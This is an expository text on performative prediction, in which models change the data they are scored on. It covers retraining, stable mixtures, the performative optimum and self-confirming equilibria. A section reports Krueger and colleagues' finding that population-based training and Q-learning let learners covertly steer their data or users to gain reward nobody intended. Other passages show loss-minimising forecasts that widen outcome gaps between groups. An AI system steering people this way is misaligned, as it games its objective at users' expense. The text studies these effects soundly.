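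The condition can also be much stricter than necessary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a lender using about 18,000 real credit records, with applicants who could alter three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. The researchers also tried adjusting the model by one small step per round. None of those runs met the theoretical condition for that method, but the ones with low sensitivity converged anyway. The applicants' reactions were simulated, so these results are not evidence of how real borrowers behave.

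### Damping strong feedback

One remedy for strong feedback is to make each new model react less. Hardt does this by adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. The best prediction is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the motorway forecaster's rule becomes

next forecast = (10 − 1.5p) / 2 = 5 − 0.75p.

Each error is now three-quarters the size of the last, and the forecasts settle at 5/1.75, or about 2.86. This forecast is wrong, because it leads to a delay of 5.71 minutes. But the forecaster can calculate the correct one by multiplying by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b), which is 3.5/2.5 = 1.4, and 1.4 × 2.86 = 4. This requires b, which the forecaster can estimate from two successive retrainings, as the previous section explained. After reaching 4, the forecaster should not go back to retraining without the penalty, because a slip to 4.1 would lead to 3.85, then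 4.225, and the errors would grow as before.

Another remedy is to retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that this converges for a broader class of problems, and in their experiments it also converged faster. In the motorway example, the simplest version is to publish the average of all the delays so far.

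| Forecast number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest delay only | 0 | 10 | −5 | 17.5 | −16.25 | 34.38 |
| Latest delay, penalty of 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 4.06 | 1.95 | 3.54 |
| Average of all delays | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.91 | 3.95 |

Averaging reaches the stable point itself without requiring the value of b. Each new delay counts for less as the record grows, so the overreaction fades. If b were above 1, averaging would not help, because the forecasts would still grow without limit, only more slowly.

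Hardt's main result concerns that case, where predictions are strongly self-fulfilling. As in his method of estimating feedback strength, he writes the average outcome as s + βf, where β is the feedback strength (not the smoothness constant) and s is the part that the model does not influence, which he calls the stable signal. Suppose two videos on a site have stable signals of 10 and 4, the feedback strength is 1.5, and the site begins by predicting 0 minutes for the better video and 30 for the worse one.

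Without a penalty, the predictions become 10 and 49, then 25 and 77.5. Both keep growing, and the worse video stays ahead forever because of the site's initial mistake. With a penalty of 1, the predictions become 5 and 24.5, then 8.75 and 20.4. The better video overtakes at the fifth retraining, and the predictions settle at 20 and 8, in the same proportion as the signals. Hardt proves that with positive feedback the predictions settle in proportion to the signals whenever δ is greater than β − 1, however weak the signal is. In his illustration, a click depends 90 percent on where the platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, and repeated retraining still leads the platform to rank items by quality.

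However, only the proportions between the predictions are right. The site predicts 20 minutes for the better video when visitors watch for 40. Rescaling does not help here either, because the formal stable points are −20 and −8 minutes. A site that needs only a ranking can skip the penalty and rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each fit. This works for any positive feedback strength, but slowly when the signal is weak. In the 90-to-10 case, the bound on the misalignment (measured by the tangent of half the angle between predictions and signal) falls by a tenth per round, so cutting it to a tenth of its initial value could take 22 rounds.

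These results assume an affine response, meaning that each extra unit of prediction adds the same amount to the outcome. They also hold for some curved responses if the loss is suitable. For example, the probability of a click may follow an S-shaped curve, provided its log-odds respond affinely and the model minimises the standard logistic loss.

A correct ranking also requires the feedback to be about equally strong for every item. Suppose two videos have signals of 10 and 8 and feedback strengths of 0.5 and 1. With a penalty of 1, their predictions settle at 10/1.5 = 6.7 and 8/1 = 8, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's formulas cover such cases, and he notes that the result need not match the signal. Unequal feedback seems likely on a real site, since some videos must gain far more than others from a prominent position.

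Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation (penalties of this kind) can destroy the equilibria one is looking for. For the newspaper whose prediction p led customers to withdraw 3p² − 2p³ of a bank's deposits, predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1 all came true. With a penalty of 1, only 0 remains. Even a newspaper that began by predicting total collapse would then publish 0.5, 0.25 and 0.08, and the run would die out. That is good for the bank, but the method no longer reveals that a self-sustaining run was possible, and rescaling a prediction of 0 cannot recover the equilibrium at 1. More generally, any penalty strong enough to make retraining a contraction leaves only one equilibrium, because a contraction has only one fixed point.

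### When no single model is stable

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that a stable point may not exist, using an outcome that is 0 if the prediction exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. For example, a school might predict each pupil's risk of dropping out and help those whose predicted risk is above 1/2. Suppose the help always works and every pupil without it drops out. If the school predicts 0 for everyone, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. After retraining, it predicts 1 for everyone, so everyone gets help and nobody drops out, and the next retraining brings the prediction back to 0. No prediction is stable because the pupils all have the same outcome, so only 0 or 1 could be correct, and predicting either one produces the other outcome.

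If the school instead fits its prediction to all past years, it predicts 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The predictions approach 1/2, while the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. No single prediction is stable, although the predictions taken together almost are.

In their work on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo make this precise with the idea of a stable mixture. The school draws a model at random from a set, and pupils react to the one it drew. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. For example, the school could use a prediction of 0.5 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Half the pupils then drop out, and the average squared error is 0.255. The best single prediction for those data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture falls short of stability by 0.005. Moving 0.51 closer to 0.5 makes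 this gap as small as one likes, but the gap never reaches zero.

Such mixtures come from no-regret algorithms. In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks a model and then learns the scoring rule, which an adversary may choose after seeing the model. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. It has no regret if this difference grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round falls towards zero.

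Retraining on only the latest data fails the test. In the school example, its loss is 1 every year, whereas always predicting 1/2 would give a loss of 0.25. Fitting the model to data from all past years passes, with an average regret of 0.30 after six rounds and 0.025 after a hundred. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, also passes for convex losses if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

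Choosing with equal probability among the T models produced by any no-regret algorithm gives a mixture within regret/T of stability. To prove this, we run the algorithm in the real system and score each model on one case drawn from the data that model produced. By the definition of regret, the total loss exceeds that of any single model on the same cases by at most the regret. The algorithm fixed each model before its case was drawn, so the sampling error averages out to zero. The mixture's expected loss therefore exceeds any single model's expected loss on the same data by at most regret/T.

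This argument holds however people react, because the regret bound holds even against an adversary who sees each model before responding, and a reacting population can do nothing worse. The same reasoning covers several firms whose predictions affect one another, and people who remember earlier models. When people remember earlier models, however, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models as deployed, not to a mixture of them that someone samples from later.

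A mixture of models may be harder to use than to find. A road authority would have to pick one forecast at random each day and give it to everybody. A lender that is not allowed to assign interest rates at random could hardly pick a scoring model at random for each applicant.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

An organisation that insists on one model may find a stable one too hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class and include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The difficulty begins at a ρ closer to 1 as the approximation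 gets finer. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases already exist at a ρ of about 1.07.

The result holds even for a squared loss and an affine response. The motorway example is easy to solve, but the hard cases have many parameters, each of which has to stay between 0 and 1. Some parameters end up at a limit and others do not, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra parameter. Without limits, an affine response leads to a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns about the system only by refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

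Mixtures avoid this difficulty because they only have to meet a weaker requirement. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, but players who all use no-regret algorithms easily reach a weaker equilibrium in which their choices may be correlated. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular lending model with strong feedback may still have a stable point that is easy to find.

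### Reducing the number of deployments

A no-regret algorithm may need very many deployments. For convex losses in general, the guaranteed gap for gradient descent shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a gap one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many rounds. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues pointed out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that an organisation can update a model's parameters as often as it likes between deployments without affecting the data. Organisations are often much more limited in how often they can deploy. A social media platform might gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release only a few dozen models a year.

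In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* how to find a stable mixture with roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted gap. Their method deploys a model near the middle of the range of possible models and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. It discards the part of the range that lies uphill and repeats these steps on the rest. Finally, it computes how often to use each deployed model, which requires no further deployments.

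With one parameter, this means repeatedly halving an interval. In the school example, a prediction of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 1, so the school discards all predictions below 0.5. It then tries 0.75, gets an outcome of 0, and discards all predictions above 0.75. Next it tries 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125. After these five deployments, an even mixture of 0.5 and 0.53125 is within 0.016 of stability. Fitting to all past data had not got that close after a hundred deployments.

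When the permitted gap is small, no method can do substantially better in the worst case. But the number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need millions of deployments. The method also requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. Convexity can't simply be dropped, because Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture is at least 0.25 from stability.

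Where the older theory applies, a single model can replace the mixture. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is approximately stable. Unlike plain retraining, averaging does not slow down as ρ approaches 1, and it works even when ρ equals 1. Averaging fails in the school example, where the response jumps. The average of 0.5 and 0.53125 is above one half, so every pupil would get help and the prediction would be wrong.

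### Stable models with high losses or bad outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable points lie close to the performative optimum when feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε is again the sensitivity and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When feedback is stronger, this bound can be too loose to be useful. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case a stable point has the highest loss of any model.

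This can happen even when retraining converges. Suppose a teacher announces a probability p that pupils will pass an exam, and the announcement affects their confidence so that the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The sensitivity is 0.8, so the theorem applies. A teacher who starts at 0.9 and retrains will announce 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually 0.5, the only stable point. Half the pupils then pass, and the average squared error is 0.25, the highest any announcement produces. The bound is uninformative here because it allows a distance of 1.6 between probabilities, which can differ by at most 1.

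Announcing 1 would give an average squared error of only 0.10, since 90 percent of pupils would pass. Announcing 0 would give the same error, even though 90 percent would fail. The loss measures only how well the teacher predicts, so it ranks the two announcements equally, and retraining moves the announcement away from both.

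## Choosing a policy with its own effects taken into account

Retraining led the teacher to announce a pass probability of 0.5, the worst choice available, because each refit treated the latest exam results as fixed. A teacher who knew how pupils respond could instead compare announcements by the results each would bring about. The performative risk of a policy θ is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

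PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ).

The performative optimum is the policy with the lowest performative risk. The policy appears twice in the formula because a new policy changes both the predictions and the data used to score them.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the optimum can differ from a stable point. Take two equally large groups of people, labelled X = +1 and X = −1, and an outcome Y that is either 1 or 0. The forecaster chooses a number t and predicts that Y = 1 with probability 1/2 + tX. The true probability is

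1/2 + (m + e·t)X,

where m is the difference between the groups that exists anyway and e is the feedback strength. Let q = m + e·t. The average squared error has two parts. One is the scatter of the outcomes, 1/4 − q², which no forecast can remove. The other is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, (q − t)². Together they give

PR(t) = 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t².

This is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e), provided e is below 1/2. At a stable point the gap is zero, so q = t, which gives t = m/(1 − e). The table uses m = 0.1 and e = 0.25.

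| t | Forecast for X = +1 | True probability | Scatter | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimum) | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.2194 | 0.0156 | 0.235 |

The stable forecast is exactly right about both groups. The optimal forecast is off by 5 percentage points for each, but it has a lower loss because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes people more predictable.

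### Why data from one policy cannot identify the optimum

A forecaster at the stable point sees a true probability of 0.633 in one group and 0.367 in the other. Many combinations of m and e would produce those figures, and the best next step depends on which combination is correct.

| m | e | Risk if t were 0.2 | Best t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | −0.2 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0.133 | 0 | 0.2367 | 0.133 |
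| 0.100 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.2233 | as large as possible |

More data from the same policy would only measure 0.633 more precisely. Even very demanding accuracy checks can't show whether another policy would have had a lower loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape their own data and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The paper proves that these predictors are approximately stable, but a stable predictor may not have the lowest loss.

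### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two terms:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on the current data + change in that loss once the data respond to θ.

Learning lowers the first term by describing the current system better, while steering lowers the second. In the coin example, moving from the stable point to the optimum raises the loss on the current data from 0.2322 to 0.2367, and the response then lowers it to 0.23. An analyst who tested the optimum on stored records would therefore reject it. The teacher example is more extreme, because announcing 1 when half the pupils pass has a loss of 0.5 on the current results, but the announcement changes the results and the loss falls to 0.10.

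A lower loss need not be good for the people concerned. If Y = 1 means repaying a loan, the optimal forecast raises repayment in one group from 63.3 to 65 percent and lowers it in the other from 36.7 to 35 percent. The overall rate stays at 50 percent, but the gap between the groups widens. The harm to one group reduces the forecaster's loss exactly as much as the benefit to the other, because squared error falls when outcomes become more predictable, whether through more repayment or more default.

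Steering can also work without moving the average outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which a higher forecast makes outcomes more scattered. Suppose the average is always 10 and the standard deviation is half the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, with an average squared error of 25. A forecast of 8 misses the average by 2 but reduces the standard deviation to 4, so the average squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. This forecast is optimal, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an estimate of the average.

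Anyone who cares which outcomes occur has to include that preference in the loss. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the data a policy produces, such as a penalty for a high default rate. For the teacher, even a tiny penalty for each failed exam breaks the tie between announcing 0 and announcing 1, making 1 the optimum. Retraining would still end at 0.5, because each refit treats the number of failures as fixed. The penalty then adds the same amount to the loss of every possible announcement and doesn't affect the choice.

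Whether a forecaster may steer deliberately is an ethical question. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, discusses epidemiological models from the COVID-19 pandemic. Many predicted exponential growth in cases, but growth was often only linear, partly because people reacted to the predictions. Some philosophers count this effect in the models' favour. Winsberg and Harvard object that influencing the outcome is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", since scientists would be imposing their own values while appearing neutral. Ortmann replies that steering need not involve deceit, and that when forecasters cannot avoid influencing the outcome, some choice must be justifiable. This reply is persuasive for the newspaper in the bank example, which had several correct predictions to choose from and would affect depositors whichever it printed. It is less persuasive for the forecast of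 8, because an accurate forecast was available.

### Following a gradient that includes the response

The usual way to lower a loss is to work out its slope and move downhill. The slope of the performative risk has two parts: the change in loss with the data held fixed, and the change caused by the data's response. In the coin example, these are 2(t − q) and −2et. At the stable point the fixed-data part is zero, which is why retraining stops there. The response part is −0.067, so a slightly larger t would lower the risk.

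*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, an algorithm that estimates both parts. The analyst must know the general form of the data, for example that they follow a bell curve whose centre depends on the model. After each deployment, the algorithm estimates the centre and compares it with earlier estimates to see how it moves. If t = 0 gave q = 0.1 and t = 0.1 gave q = 0.125, the feedback strength is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25, and the algorithm can then calculate the response part. The algorithm needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it is unusable for large models unless the response can be described with far fewer numbers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a newer estimator of this gradient that is meant to scale better.

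Izzo and colleagues analyse a loss function that fits a trader whose purchases move the price. Suppose a share is underpriced by 1 and each unit bought raises its price by 1. A trader who keeps buying as long as the share is underpriced will buy 1 unit, which eliminates both the underpricing and the profit. Buying half a unit leaves the share underpriced by 0.5 and earns 0.25, the maximum possible profit. For this type of loss, the stable point is always twice the optimum.

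When the form of the data is unknown, a forecaster can estimate the slope by deploying policies with small random changes and recording the loss of each. Such derivative-free methods are slow. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest risk is roughly proportional to d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and a Δ of 0.01, d²/Δ² is a million.

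### When moving downhill leads to the optimum

Moving downhill is only sure to reach the lowest point if the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, and it may not be, even when the loss is convex. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) shows this using the coin with m = 0, for which PR(t) = 1/4 + (1 − 2e)t². When e is between 1/2 and 1, the bowl is upside down, and retraining converges to its highest point, t = 0. The teacher's case has this form, with e = 0.8.

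Miller and colleagues found a general condition, which uses the constants from the theory of retraining (sensitivity ε, smoothness β and curvature γ). It also requires a property they call mixture dominance. Take any two policies, deploy the one halfway between them, and compare its data with an even blend of the data from the two. The loss of any fixed model must be no higher on the halfway policy's data than on the blend, and the same must hold for every other proportion. The performative risk then has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, so it is convex whenever

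ε ≤ γ/(2β).

Retraining converges up to γ/β, so the limit for convexity is half as high. In the coin example γ and β are both 2, which puts the limit at e = 1/2, as the formula for PR(t) shows directly. (The coin satisfies mixture dominance because its probabilities are linear in t, which makes the halfway policy's data identical to the blend.)

No higher limit would work for every problem, but many particular problems are convex under much stronger feedback. For the motorway forecast, where a forecast of p led to a delay of 10 − 1.5p minutes, the average squared error is (10 − 2.5p)² plus a constant for random variation. This is convex with its minimum at p = 4, so small downhill steps on the performative risk reach the forecast that retraining moved away from. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) notes that the convexity of the performative risk is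 generally hard to verify. It depends on the distribution map, which the forecaster doesn't know.

### Fitting a model of the response

Instead of feeling their way downhill, forecasters can spend some deployments on learning the response and then calculate the best policy. Miller and colleagues do this for data of the form

z = z₀ + μθ,

where z₀ is what the data would have been without any feedback and μ is a table of numbers that says how far each parameter moves each variable. The method deploys randomly chosen policies and estimates μ by least squares. It then deploys θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀, and uses both to simulate the data under any other policy. In the coin example, deploying t = 0 and t = 0.1 is enough to recover m = 0.1 and e = 0.25 and calculate the optimum of 0.2. With d parameters, recovering μ takes at least d + 1 different policies, including the zero one. The number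 of samples grows like d/Δ if the data have about as many variables as the model has parameters, and d/Δ is 1,000 in the case where the derivative-free figure was a million. If the lender later adopts a different loss, it can calculate a new optimum without further trials.

In Miller and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants who alter their records, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With weak feedback, both were still clearly more accurate than retraining. With very strong feedback, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 samples. But the simulated applicants responded in exactly the linear way that the two-stage method assumes, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work if they responded differently.

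Using a wrong response model can lead to a higher risk than using no model. Suppose q rises linearly until t = 0.1 and then stays at 0.125. From the same two trials, the forecaster would still estimate an optimum of 0.2, but its risk would be 0.24, compared with 0.2344 for the stable point at 0.125. The forecaster could discover the error after deployment, because 62.5 percent of the first group would have Y = 1 instead of the expected 65 percent.

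Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Lin and Zrnic (2023) bounded the excess risk of a method that uses a response model. The excess risk is at most the sum of a misspecification error, which more data does not reduce, and a statistical error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Methods with no response model avoid the misspecification error, but their statistical error shrinks much more slowly. An imperfect model can therefore be the better choice when data are scarce.

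### Searching without convexity or a response model

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks an option and observes how well it does, balancing the need to try new options against using the best one so far. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, adapted this idea to policies that change their data. Their algorithm needs only upper limits on the strength of the feedback and on how fast the loss changes with the data.

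An ordinary bandit algorithm gets one number from each trial, the loss of the option it tried. A forecaster who deploys a policy gets a data set and can calculate the loss of every other policy on it. The only unknown is how far the data would move, and the limit on feedback strength bounds that. In the coin example, a forecaster at the stable point who knows that e lies between −0.25 and 0.25 can evaluate t = 0.5 without trying it. Its loss on the current data is 0.367, and the response could lower that by at most 0.092, which would still leave it above 0.2322, so the forecaster can rule it out. The same calculation rules out every t below 0.089 or above 0.267 after one deployment, if we ignore sampling error.

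Jagadeesan and colleagues use performative regret to measure how much is lost during the search. It is the total performative risk of the deployed policies minus the total performative risk of deploying the optimum over the same period. This standard is stricter than the regret in the previous section, which compared models on the data that had appeared. A teacher who always announces 0.5 has no regret by the earlier standard, because no other fixed announcement would have done better on those results, but has a performative regret of 0.15 per exam.

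After T deployments, the guaranteed gap to the lowest risk shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is a measure of dimension that is at most the number of parameters and may be much lower. Halving the gap takes 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and 4,096 times as many if d is 10. The guaranteed gap is smaller when feedback is weaker, and with no feedback a single deployment would leave only sampling error. The guarantee is of little practical use to a lender with strong feedback and dozens of parameters, who would also have to apply each trial lending rule to real applicants.

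### Is this an ordinary problem with a larger model?

Someone trained in economics or control theory might object that nothing here is reflexive, because the performative risk is a fixed function of the policy and minimising a fixed function is ordinary optimisation. On this view, the problem only seemed to change because the original model left out people's responses.

The objection is mathematically correct. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move, followers respond, and the leader chooses with their response in mind. The performative optimum is the leader's best choice. The problem is also a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions that change the state of its environment and earn rewards. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' formulation, each action is the deployment of a model, the distribution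 map determines the next state, and the risk serves as the reward. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that any problem of this kind can be recast as reinforcement learning or as a bandit problem, but warned that doing so discards structure that makes it tractable. The bandit search is an example, since a standard bandit method would not use the data set that comes with each trial.

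Enlarging the model to include the system's response removes the apparent paradox of a search that undermines itself. It also shows that the target is the optimum rather than a stable point. If the response is known well enough to simulate, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy before anyone deploys it.

In practice the response is rarely known, and it can't be learned by writing D(θ) into the model. A chess program can play millions of practice games against a simulator that follows the real rules, but a lender has only one population of borrowers. It can learn how they respond only by deploying lending rules, and it can't reset the borrowers afterwards.

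The enlarged model may still be too small. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) considers populations that adapt gradually, so that their earlier state matters too. If the coin's response is only half complete when the forecaster measures it, moving t from 0 to 0.2 raises q from 0.1 to 0.125 instead of 0.15. The forecaster will then estimate a feedback strength of 0.125 and calculate an optimum of 0.133, when the true optimum is 0.2. The paper's remedy is to model the state as well, which works if the analyst tracks the right state. A Stackelberg model also assumes that the leader moves first, but users who avoid clicking on a video because they don't want more like it are anticipating the site's next model, which makes it unclear who leads.

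The larger model also treats learning and steering alike, since both lower the same number. A site that wants better recommendations but does not want to make its users more predictable must add that distinction to the objective. (Enlarging the model raises further difficulties when the users' preferences define the objective.)

### Whether training finds steering unasked

So far the forecaster has looked for the optimum on purpose. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a training procedure might produce steering that nobody intended. They called a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". They did not consider such shifts bad in themselves, since a collision warning, for instance, is supposed to prevent the collision it predicts.

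They built two small tests in which a learner could gain by steering but was not meant to. One was a prediction task with two random targets, both zero on average. Predicting zero for both is best at any single moment, but predicting more than 0.5 for one removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point next time. They set the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it should never cooperate.

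Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time, as expected, because it follows only the part of the gradient that holds the data fixed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Neither the loss nor the reward had changed, but with large populations the learners often began to steer. This outer selection compares learners by results on data they have already influenced, so it is in effect a crude derivative-free search on the performative risk. A company that tries several versions of a recommendation system for months and keeps the one with the best figures would be doing much the same.

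Steering could also appear without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and it credited that reward to its current move instead of the earlier one.

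The researchers also simulated a news site where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the site less. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed sooner to a single type of reader. The extra drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that less accurate systems could not exploit their influence on readers. Since the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that the training method can amplify such an effect, but not how large the effect is on real sites.

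The proposed remedy, context swapping, moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gave up reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner in that copy got the benefit. This brought steering close to the level of ordinary training in both small tests, with some exceptions for small populations, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

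## When the data confirm a wrong model

A poor policy can keep looking correct if it prevents the observations that would show its model is wrong. One example in the airline industry is the spiral-down effect, which Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. An airline that sells the same seats at two fares must decide how many to protect, meaning to hold back from low-fare buyers for travellers who would pay more.

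Suppose a plane has 100 seats, sold at fares of 200 and 400. Thirty travellers will pay no more than 200. Another 60 would pay 400 but will take a cheap seat if they can get one. The two groups share the cheap seats in proportion to their requests, so two-thirds of these seats go to people who would have paid 400. On each flight, the airline protects as many seats for full-fare passengers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight. The table starts with 60 protected seats and rounds to whole seats.

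| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap seats sold | Full-fare seats sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 33 | 21,333 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 16 | 19,556 |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 4 | 18,370 |
| 4 | 4 | 90 | 0 | 18,000 |

From then on the airline expects no full-fare demand, so it reserves no seats for full-fare passengers and sells none at full fare. Every later flight therefore confirms its forecast. Selling only at 400 would have brought in 24,000.

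Full-fare sales here equal two-thirds of the number of protected seats, minus 6.7, with a minimum of zero. The feedback strength is therefore 2/3, which is weak enough for retraining to converge, but it converges to the worst policy.

The airline's rule is close to the industry's standard one, Littlewood's rule. Under Littlewood's rule, an airline holds seats for full-fare travellers up to the point where the chance of selling one more at full fare equals the low fare divided by the full fare. With fares of 200 and 400 that chance is one half, so the airline holds a number of seats equal to the median full-fare demand. The rule is correct if each traveller wants only one kind of ticket and the low-fare travellers book first. It goes wrong when the airline estimates full-fare demand from past full-fare sales, because those sales depend on how many low-fare seats it offered.

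Updating such a model can be worse than leaving it alone. In a conference paper of the same name, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a 100-seat plane with fares of 1 and 0.7, whose revenue manager overlooks the travellers willing to buy either ticket. Under the original model, the manager would protect 70 seats and earn about 91. The best level is 95 seats. If the manager instead starts by protecting all 100 and keeps updating the model from sales, within 2,000 flights the manager is protecting none and earning 70.

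These examples are constructed, so they don't show how much real airlines lose, but the customer behaviour they mainly depend on seems common. *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* (Cao, Kleywegt and Wang) reports that booking data often show an unusually large share of customers choosing the cheapest fare on offer. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) tested a version of the standard method that allows for such customers, and found that it reduced the spiral in simulations but didn't end it.

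### Self-confirming equilibrium

The airline ends up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while the equilibrium lasts. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. The airline believes that nobody will pay 400. Nobody does on the flights it runs, because they all have plenty of cheap seats, but some passengers would pay 400 on a flight without them.

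Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs superstitions and distinguish two ways they can do harm. A government may try a bad policy because of a superstition, in which case the results will sooner or later show the mistake. The economist Robert Lucas had warned of this case, in which a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under the next. Or a government may avoid a good policy because of a superstition, in which case no new data appear and the belief can last indefinitely.

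Laboratory results suggest that the second kind of loss can be large. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. A player who refuses an offer knows how much money they are giving up, but the proposer doesn't know whether a less generous offer would have been accepted. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much from not knowing this as the other players knowingly gave up.

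### Sargent's account of American inflation

American inflation was low in the early 1960s, climbed during the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve. The economist Thomas Sargent proposed in a 1999 book that the government had been estimating a wrong model, acting on it, and re-estimating it from the results. Sargent and Söderström (2000) summarise the theory in *The conquest of American inflation*. In their model, inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise. With simple numbers,

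unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

The government leaves out expected inflation and fits a straight line between unemployment and inflation. It then chooses the inflation rate that minimises unemployment² + inflation².

Suppose inflation has been around zero and people expect it to stay there. Small errors in controlling inflation cause small surprises, so the records fit the line "unemployment = 5 − inflation". The best choice on that line is 2.5 percent inflation, which gives 2.5 percent unemployment. The plan works until people come to expect the inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5 percent, and the line fitted to the latest data becomes "unemployment = 7.5 − inflation". The best choice is now 3.75 percent inflation. The next is about 4.4 percent, and later choices approach 5 percent.

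At 5 percent the line is 10 − inflation, and it correctly describes every small variation that the government produces. It also implies that ending inflation would double unemployment to 10 percent, although unemployment would in fact return to 5 once people expected stable prices. The government's loss is 50, when it could be 25. Sargent and Söderström call this an "experimentation trap". Because the government holds inflation steady, expectations hardly move, and the data contain no evidence of what expectations do. (A government that knew the true model might still choose 5 percent, because of the problem of time inconsistency, which the next section explains.)

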